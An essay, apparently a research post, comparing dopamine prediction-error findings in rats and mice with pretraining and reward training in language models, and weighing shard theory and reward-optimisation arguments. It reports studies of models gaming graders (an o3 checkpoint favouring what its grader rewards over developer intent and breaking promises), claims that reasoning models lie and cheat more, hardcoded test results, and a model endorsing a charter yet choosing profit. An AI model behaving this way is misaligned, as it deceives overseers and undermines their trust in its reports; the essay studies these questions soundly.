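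Activating dopamine neurons during the sound strengthened the aversion to the sugar water. Silencing these neurons with a drug weakened it, so that the mice no longer differed clearly from mice that had never been ill. Mice normally don't develop the aversion if they have had 64 pairings of sound and sugar instead of 16, but they did when their dopamine neurons were activated.

The team reproduced the main results in a simulation based on Gardner's account, in which activation enlarges errors about sensory features. The mice had earlier learned about sugar, so they weren't learning in the complete absence of reward, and most of the experiments used only one reward. Fry and colleagues also measured more dopamine when mice ate a kind of pellet whose memory had been linked to illness. In the simulation, this comes from surprise that no illness followed. But a mouse that expects illness and stays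 well has also done better than expected, so a reward prediction error based on inferred value might explain that result too.

### Accounts that keep value at the centre

An animal can infer the value of a cue that has never been paired with reward. If a rat knows that A comes before B and B before food, it can infer that A predicts food. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment in which dopamine neurons responded to a cue like A, even though reward had never followed it. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* takes this as evidence that dopamine signals draw on a world model. The signal could still represent value, but value inferred from that model instead of retrieved from stored estimates.

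Inferred values could even train cached ones. In a dual-process version of the theory, the error becomes

$$\delta = r + \gamma\big[k\,V_{\text{inferred}}(\text{next}) + (1-k)\,V_{\text{cached}}(\text{next})\big] - V_{\text{cached}}(\text{now})$$

where $k$ sets how much the inferred value counts. Suppose a rat knows that food lies at the end of a corridor but has no cached values for the corridor yet. With an inferred value of 0.8 at the next step, $k$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the error is 0.36 before any food appears. This could explain why dopamine often climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and why the climb flattens after long training, once the cached values have caught up.

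It doesn't explain the first phase of sensory preconditioning, though. No cue has yet been followed by food, so there is no value to infer and every term in the formula is zero. The conditioned reinforcement results are also a problem. If A gives the rat access to the value of food through a world model, one might expect the rat to press for A, but it doesn't. Sharpe and colleagues therefore speculate that dopamine neurons' response to such a cue may have nothing to do with value, inferred or cached.

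Defenders of the reward prediction error can also widen what counts as reward, so that a new sound has some value because it might turn out to be useful. This bonus would produce a response to unfamiliar cues, and a smaller one to cues the animal can predict. Costa and colleagues object that responses to A and C should then have grown as the cues came to predict something valuable, but the responses shrank. That objection isn't decisive, since a bonus that fades quickly could hide the growth. The swapped partners are harder for this account to explain.

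They can also keep the signal as it is and argue that it trains more than estimates of value. Alexander and Gershman (2021), in *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, propose that the errors also train the brain's representation of the animal's situation, such as where it is or how much time has passed. Their simulations reproduce dopamine's involvement in timing, movement and category learning. On this view, dopamine's effects on things other than value aren't evidence against a reward signal. But the proposal doesn't by itself explain why dopamine would respond to an unexpected neutral sound in an animal that expects no reward.

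### Learning backwards from reward

Jeong and colleagues (2022) rejected the reward prediction error for a different reason. They argued that animals learn mainly by looking back from an important event and asking what came before it. Suppose a mouse hears a tone 20 times in a day and finds food 10 times, and the tone comes before eight of the meals. The tone then preceded 80% of the meals. The mouse can convert this into a forecast by multiplying by the number of meals and dividing by the number of tones, which gives 0.8 × 10/20, or a 40% chance of food after each tone.

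In this theory, dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning, so some dopamine responses should differ from a reward prediction error. When mice received drops of sugar water at random times, their dopamine response to each drop grew with experience. Under the standard theory, the response should have stayed the same, or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

The idea could also explain the 2017 optogenetic results. An artificial dopamine burst at the start of X would mark X as important, and the rat would then learn that C had come before it. This explanation requires neither a value for C nor a separate error for every sensory feature.

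In 2025, Qian and colleagues tested the retrospective theory against temporal-difference learning. They taught mice that a cue came before a reward, then gave them extra rewards at other times. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue came before the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The retrospective model didn't predict this pattern, but temporal-difference learning did, provided that it suitably represented the waiting time between trials.

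That proviso makes the standard theory very flexible, because a researcher who can choose what to assume about how the animal represents its situation can often make a reward prediction error fit the data afterwards. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training neural networks with temporal-difference learning. The networks developed similar representations without being given them.

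### Action prediction errors

Animals also tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it is still the best choice. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal in mice that seems to teach this kind of habit. The mice had to choose between two sides depending on the pitch of a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed the mouse's movements in a way that matched an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and the action expected. For the action the mouse chooses, a simple version is

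$$\delta_{\text{action}} = 1 - H(s,a)$$

where $H(s,a)$ is how strongly the animal expects to take action $a$ after sound $s$. If a mouse goes left after a high tone and the existing habit has a strength of 0.2, the error is 0.8, and the habit grows. Whether the choice earned a reward doesn't enter the formula. When the researchers manipulated this signal, the results supported a value-free role in which it strengthens the link between a sound and whatever action the mouse has just taken.

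Action prediction errors can't teach a mouse which side is correct. If the mouse chooses at random, it will only become more used to choosing at random. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, reward prediction errors elsewhere in the striatum first make the correct choice more common, and action prediction errors then turn it into a stable habit. The habit therefore still depends on reward, even though the signal that stabilizes it doesn't track value.

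This is further evidence that dopamine can drive learning without assigning value, but it doesn't show that animals have prediction errors about neutral sounds. They could have prediction errors only for actions and rewards.

### Open disputes

Most researchers in this debate accept that dopamine often behaves like a reward prediction error when rewards are involved. They disagree about whether that is its main function or one case of a general signal for prediction errors. The answer may vary between brain regions. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, a 2026 study of mice, separated the effects of stimulus strength and reward prediction error, and found that regions weight the two differently. A strong dopamine response to a loud sound in one region therefore needn't be a prediction error.

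It is also unclear how dopamine could carry errors about thousands of features. An optical fibre activates many neurons at once, regardless of what each normally signals. If that added the same error to every feature, C should have become linked to many things that weren't there. The rats learned about X, so the content of the association probably came from the brain activity that X was causing at the time. The artificial burst may then have controlled only how much the rats learned, even if natural bursts carry more information. Groups of neurons do carry information about the identity of a reward, but Carvalho and colleagues note that researchers still don't know how the brain would use a signal with so many parts.

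Experiments with drugs that block dopamine receptors have given mixed results. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, paired a tone with a light, then paired the second cue with a mild shock and measured how much rats froze at the first. Blocking either D1 or D2 receptors during the tone-light pairings weakened this learning. A drug that blocks both types had no effect, even at a dose high enough to reduce rats' efforts to get food. If learning about neutral cues simply requires dopamine, blocking both types should have weakened it at least as much as blocking one.

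## Where the comparison with dopamine holds and where it fails

The animal experiments invite a comparison with language models. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Animals can learn which neutral events follow which by correcting their predictions, with no reward present.
2. This learning stays hidden until reward gives it a use, and then it shapes what the animal does.
3. In pretraining, a language model learns which text follows which by correcting its predictions, also with no reward.
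4. Later reward training mostly puts to use what pretraining taught.
5. Two learners that are alike in these ways get their dispositions from the same kind of source.
6. So a language model's dispositions come mainly from prediction, and reward only brings them out.

Sharpe and colleagues' experiments support the first two steps for rats. Step 3 describes pretraining. Yue and colleagues defend something like step 4 for reasoning, and Marks and colleagues for character. Step 5 is an inference from comparing the two fields and comes from neither of them, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

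The argument also barely depends on dopamine. Psychologists can observe sensory preconditioning without recording neurons, and the rats would search for food at the tone whatever chemical was responsible. The dopamine experiments added the surprising finding that a signal long associated with reward also takes part in this learning. Nothing in language models obviously corresponds to that finding.

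### The same error, without reward

In the account by Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman, dopamine signals an error for each event the animal might have predicted. If the errors concern only the very next event, which means setting $\gamma$ to 0, they have the same form as the pushes that a language model's scores receive in pretraining:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{1}[s' = j] - M(s,j)}_{\text{event } j \text{, for a rat}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{1}[x_t = j] - p_\theta(j \mid x_{<t})}_{\text{token } j \text{, for a model}}$$

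If a rat's expectation of a light has a strength of 0.1, its error when the light comes on is 0.9, the same as for a language model that gave the correct next token a probability of 0.1. Both should also show blocking. If one phrase in a document already makes the next word almost certain, the model's error is close to zero, so it learns almost nothing about a second clue in the same passage.

The match is exact, but it is weak evidence that brains and language models are especially alike, because any system that learns by correcting its errors behaves this way, including a simple spam filter. Neuroscientists also still disagree about whether dopamine carries error signals this detailed.

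### Learning that waits for reward

The closest thing to sensory preconditioning in a language model is probably the cheese experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

| Phase | Rats | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a link | A tone comes before a light. | Documents explain a taste in cheese by a belief in affordable goods. |
| Giving it a use | The light comes before food. | Example chats show the taste in cheese. |
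| Test | Rats look for food at the tone. | The model favours affordable goods in other matters. |

In both cases, a link that the learner had already picked up determined what later training did. But the language model's later training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is also prediction. Baines and colleagues did test reward in their experiment with trading ships, and found that earlier exposure to text about the charter made much less difference when it was followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning than when it was followed by SFT.

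But the charter was also harder to follow than profit, so a cleaner test would link two habits that are equally easy. Researchers could train a model on documents in which people who use metric units end their letters with a proverb and people who use imperial units end theirs with a joke. They would then use RL to reward metric units, but only on questions that call for a single measurement, which leaves no room for a proverb. Similarly, the rats never encountered the tone while they were learning about food. If the model's letters contained more proverbs afterwards, reward would have acted through a link that the model had learned by prediction alone.

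The o3 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI looks like another parallel. The model learned from documents, with no reward attached, what its grader would reward, and its choices on later tasks changed accordingly. The researchers relied on the model's earlier learning, since they chose authorities that a capable model probably already represents, such as its user and its developer. The late checkpoint also resembled the rats that lost interest in pellets after an illness. In the promise test, it mostly stopped breaking its word once the documents described a grader that rewards honesty.

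However, o3 had gone through RL before it read the documents. In Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum's study, the rats that pressed a lever to get the earlier cue were the ones that had learned about food before they learned the order of the cues. So in the o3 result, the documents added new information to a tendency that reward had already strengthened, rather than supplying knowledge that had no effect until reward came.

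### One signal or two objectives

In a rat, the same dopamine neurons fire in bursts when food arrives unexpectedly and, according to Costa and colleagues' recordings, when one neutral sound replaces another. Silencing them interferes with learning about both rewards and neutral events. Developers train a language model with one formula for prediction and another for reward, mostly in separate stages, and they can save a copy of the network in between. This makes it easier to tell where a language model's dispositions come from than where a rat's do. The closest thing a language model has to this shared signal is gradient descent, which applies both kinds of update to the same weights.

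Steven Byrnes doubts that the brain mixes predictive and reward learning as thoroughly as the 2017 experiment suggests. In a forum exchange about that experiment, he argued that the brain's sensory areas can learn to predict without dopamine, by improving their models whenever a prediction fails. Areas that make decisions would need dopamine, because an animal shouldn't learn every sequence equally well. If someone jumps for a branch and it breaks, for example, the idea should come to mind less readily next time.

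Byrnes treats deciding what to predict as a choice about attention, and thinks that only reinforcement can teach it. For example, someone idly watching traffic sees a red car and then a green one. The green car is unexpected, but it contradicts nothing, because the person had no opinion about its colour. On this reading, the artificial burst may have taught the rats to attend to cue C, or to treat A and C as one thing.

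The other participant in the exchange pointed to the silencing experiment. The rats whose dopamine neurons were off presumably still registered that Y followed B unexpectedly, yet they learned less about it. Perhaps dopamine allows the brain to update a model, and the error itself comes from elsewhere. This participant didn't see why a brain would need that extra step, and Byrnes replied with the example of the two cars.

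If Byrnes is right, the brain looks more like a language model, with one process for prediction and another for reward. But then the dopamine experiments would mostly concern the reward process and would no longer support the claim that a supposed reward signal teaches predictions.

### How much a burst can specify

Byrnes's other objection is that dopamine could directly teach the brain a detailed prediction only if there were at least one dopamine neuron for each dimension of what the brain predicts. He takes these predictions to be about objects and concepts. A rat has a great many of these and keeps learning more, but its set of dopamine neurons stays fixed. The next-token error doesn't have this problem because it has one component for every token in the vocabulary.

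One can describe the effect of an artificial burst with a simple rule:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, g\, e$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in a connection, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a single number for the strength of the burst, and $e$ is a quantity that depends on what the neurons at that connection are doing. The policy gradient has the same structure, since it multiplies one number, the advantage, by a long vector that depends on the answer the model wrote. So although the rats learned a prediction from the burst, the update rule is closer in form to reward training in a language model than to pretraining.

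The rule also raises a problem for the idea that dopamine only permits learning. Suppose $e$ is the error remaining in the animal's prediction. If A predicts X perfectly, the error is zero, and no burst, however strong, can produce learning about C. If A predicts X with a strength of 0.9, the error is 0.1, and the burst would have to multiply learning tenfold for the rat to learn about C as fast as about a cue with no competitor. That isn't impossible, but the result is easier to explain if $e$ reflects which cues are active together, because a burst would then strengthen the link between C and X whether or not there was an error.

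Natural dopamine signals may carry more information than a laser pulse. In *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes proposed that different circuits receive different signals. Some would learn from the animal's overall reward, some from a narrower reward for one subsystem, and some from direct corrections, such as a signal that it was time to flinch. He later warned that the article contains important errors, mainly about how the anatomy implements the scheme. Even if the scheme is right, it has far fewer separate signals than a language model's vocabulary has tokens.

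### Why a model's predictions become behaviour

After the first phase of sensory preconditioning, the rat knows that the light follows the tone but does not act on it. In a base model, by contrast, pretraining turns observations into behaviour, as Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2*: a model that has observed that the next letter in some context is "a" writes "a" in that context. He explains in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that brains cannot do this directly, because predicting what another person will say involves incoming sound, speaking requires commands to the larynx, and no simple rule converts one into the other.

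Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. Someone may try skateboarding after an admired friend takes it up, but may become less likely to try it if a despised acquaintance does. Pretraining raises the probability of whatever text came next, regardless of who wrote it. Afterwards, the text the model is continuing determines whose manner it adopts.

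The most important failure of the analogy is that learning to predict gave the rat knowledge but no new disposition, while it gives a language model many dispositions, each tied to some context. For example, a model that has learned how patient teachers answer confused pupils will answer a confused pupil patiently if the text so far looks like a lesson. Anyone who reasoned only from the rats would therefore underestimate how much pretraining can shape a model's dispositions.

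Greenstreet and colleagues' action prediction errors are a better parallel than sensory preconditioning. When a mouse takes an action, the error is $1 - H(s,a)$, where $H(s,a)$ is how strongly that action was already predicted in that state. When a model is trained to predict a token, the push on that token's score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. In both, repetition alone strengthens a tendency to act. Unlike the mouse, though, the model learns from other people's actions rather than its own.

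That difference matters because a language model trained on its own unselected output would, on average, learn nothing. If it gives a token a probability of 0.7, it writes that token 70% of the time, and training raises the token's score by 0.3. The other 30% of the time, training lowers the score by 0.7, so the changes cancel out on average. The mouse needed reward to make one side more common before habit could take over. A language model gets that initial imbalance from the text, because people have already chosen what to write.

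Byrnes applies this to kindness. Most kindness in internet text is sincere, so a base model inherits more of it than of the treacherous kind, which ends when an opportunity arises. Training on human preferences rewards both kinds equally and so leaves their ratio unchanged, as the formula for the penalised optimum also implies. He expects RLVR to raise the treacherous share, because it rewards success however the model achieves it. He has not measured these shares, and he calls his own diagram of the argument oversimplified. His evidence about RLVR includes reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

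### Drives that an animal starts with

A rat likes sucrose before any experimenter trains it. According to Byrnes, an animal's reward function is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and makes eating when hungry good and pain bad. He estimated in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that as much as 96% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and has to learn from experience, like a network with random weights. The rest would include ready-made circuits, like the one in mice that detects birds and makes the mouse run.

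A language model also starts from random weights, but it has nothing like that remaining few per cent. Its reward function is a separate program that developers run during training and usually stop using afterwards. *Two notions of a goal* similarly notes that an agent whose training has a cut-off still chooses actions after release but no longer acquires new aims from feedback, whereas people do both throughout their lives. A rat that keeps finding the food cup empty will stop visiting it. A released model with fixed weights can adjust within a conversation, but it will start the next one with the same default behaviour.

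Having drives is different from having specific goals. *Two notions of a goal* notes that, with a few exceptions such as suckling, people aren't born aiming at particular states of the world and have to learn such aims from feedback. A base model, by contrast, has no drives when RL begins, but it can already write as someone who is hungry, ambitious or in love and acts accordingly.

Similar behaviour therefore has different causes in people and chatbots. Byrnes attributes human kindness largely to innate social drives. Without them, he argues, we would learn only facts from watching other people. Someone without these drives who saw Ahmed queue for ice cream would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but would join the queue only if they already wanted some. A chatbot's kindness can't rest on social drives of its own, but it could come from imitating people who had them.

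### Whether reward is still the source of values

If animals can learn about the world without reward, their values might not come from reward either. That would be a problem for theories associated with Alex Turner and Quintin Pope.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against the assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. The argument concerns policy-gradient algorithms, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins as it does this, so the reward strengthens those computations. If the idea of reward played no part in the robot's decisions, training will not strengthen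 that idea.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at it, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as much as obtaining reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people don't try to do that.

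Shard theory applies the same idea to people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes human values as influences on decisions that reinforcement has built up and that become active in particular contexts. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Enough of these events produce something like a value of friendship.

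The dopamine findings are compatible with most of shard theory. The theory takes predictive processing as one of its starting points, so it already allows for learning about the world without reward. It aims to explain how that knowledge comes to matter to a person. The rat experiments even support it, because the rats searched for food when they encountered a preconditioned cue but wouldn't press a lever to turn the cue on, which shows that they had acquired knowledge without a new want. Knowing that the light follows the tone doesn't explain why a rat wants sucrose, and a theory of values without reward would still have to explain that.

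Given these findings, a burst of dopamine at the friend's smile doesn't prove that joke-telling has become more attractive. If the smile was merely unexpected, the burst may have taught the person what this friend finds funny.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), by Beren Millidge, gives reward a smaller role. It proposes that human values are mainly concepts people learn through language, by much the same predictive learning as a language model, and are only loosely tied to innate drives. Once people have food and shelter, their basic rewards become too sparse to determine what they do, so they adopt goals from their model of the world and pursue them through reinforcement learning. This would explain why a book or a conversation can change someone's values. Reward still helps determine which concepts come to seem good or bad. Millidge calls the proposal speculative and almost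 certainly wrong in many respects. One commenter objected that well-fed people still care about status, and that impressing one's friends is as basic a reward as eating.

The demand to explain wants is weaker for language models. A base model can act like someone who wants something without first having a want of its own, because its training text is full of people acting on their wants. But those people want incompatible things, so something has to make one set of wants the default. Developers can do this with supervised fine-tuning, which is still prediction, or with reward.

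Pretraining also weakens Turner's original argument. The robot had no concept of reward that training could strengthen, but a language model has been trained on text about reward, graders and AIs that cheat them before its first RL update. Turner wrote in 2022 that the essay hadn't analysed this case, and has since withdrawn the argument that a model couldn't begin to seek reward because it wouldn't yet have a concept of it. The essay had also noted that training on many tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, but each task-specific habit only on its own task. *Physics of RL* later made the same point with a mathematical model.

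Turner still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimizer, and distinguishes such a model from one that cheats on a task, such as by hardcoding the expected test results. The o3 experiment falls between the two. The late checkpoint increasingly chose what it believed the grader would reward over what it believed its developers wanted. But it didn't have to choose between reward and a finished task, so it doesn't meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer.

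### Evidence or illustration

The dopamine experiments provide no direct evidence about where language models get their dispositions. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false, and Sharpe's rats would have searched for food at the cue whether language models got all their dispositions from pretraining or all of them from RL.

They could be indirect evidence if the same theory of learning covered both. Some researchers have considered this kind of evidence very important. According to *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Pope tentatively guessed that human learning within a lifetime supplies 60% of the evidence about how an agent's inner goals relate to what its training optimises, and that another 36% comes from a group of sources in which machine learning at the time was only a small part. The paper agrees that human learning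 deserves more study, but expects general theory and targeted experiments on machines to become considerably more important. Researchers have since run many such experiments, and we can use results from language models without assuming anything about how closely the models resemble rats.

Similar behaviour is also not enough to support a shared theory. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) urges researchers to compare the internal processes of language models and brains as well as their inputs and outputs. Those processes differ in the ways that matter most for the dopamine comparison. Unlike a language model, the rat may use one signal for both kinds of learning, can't turn a prediction directly into an action, and had its drives from the start.

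The dopamine findings therefore illustrate how a learner can acquire structure without reward and later use it to get something that reward has made attractive. The methods may carry over to language models better than the findings. Neuroscientists separate what an animal knows from what it values by devaluing a reward or presenting a cue on its own. Researchers seem to need similar tests for language models, since Baines and colleagues' model endorsed the charter in conversation and then chose profit.
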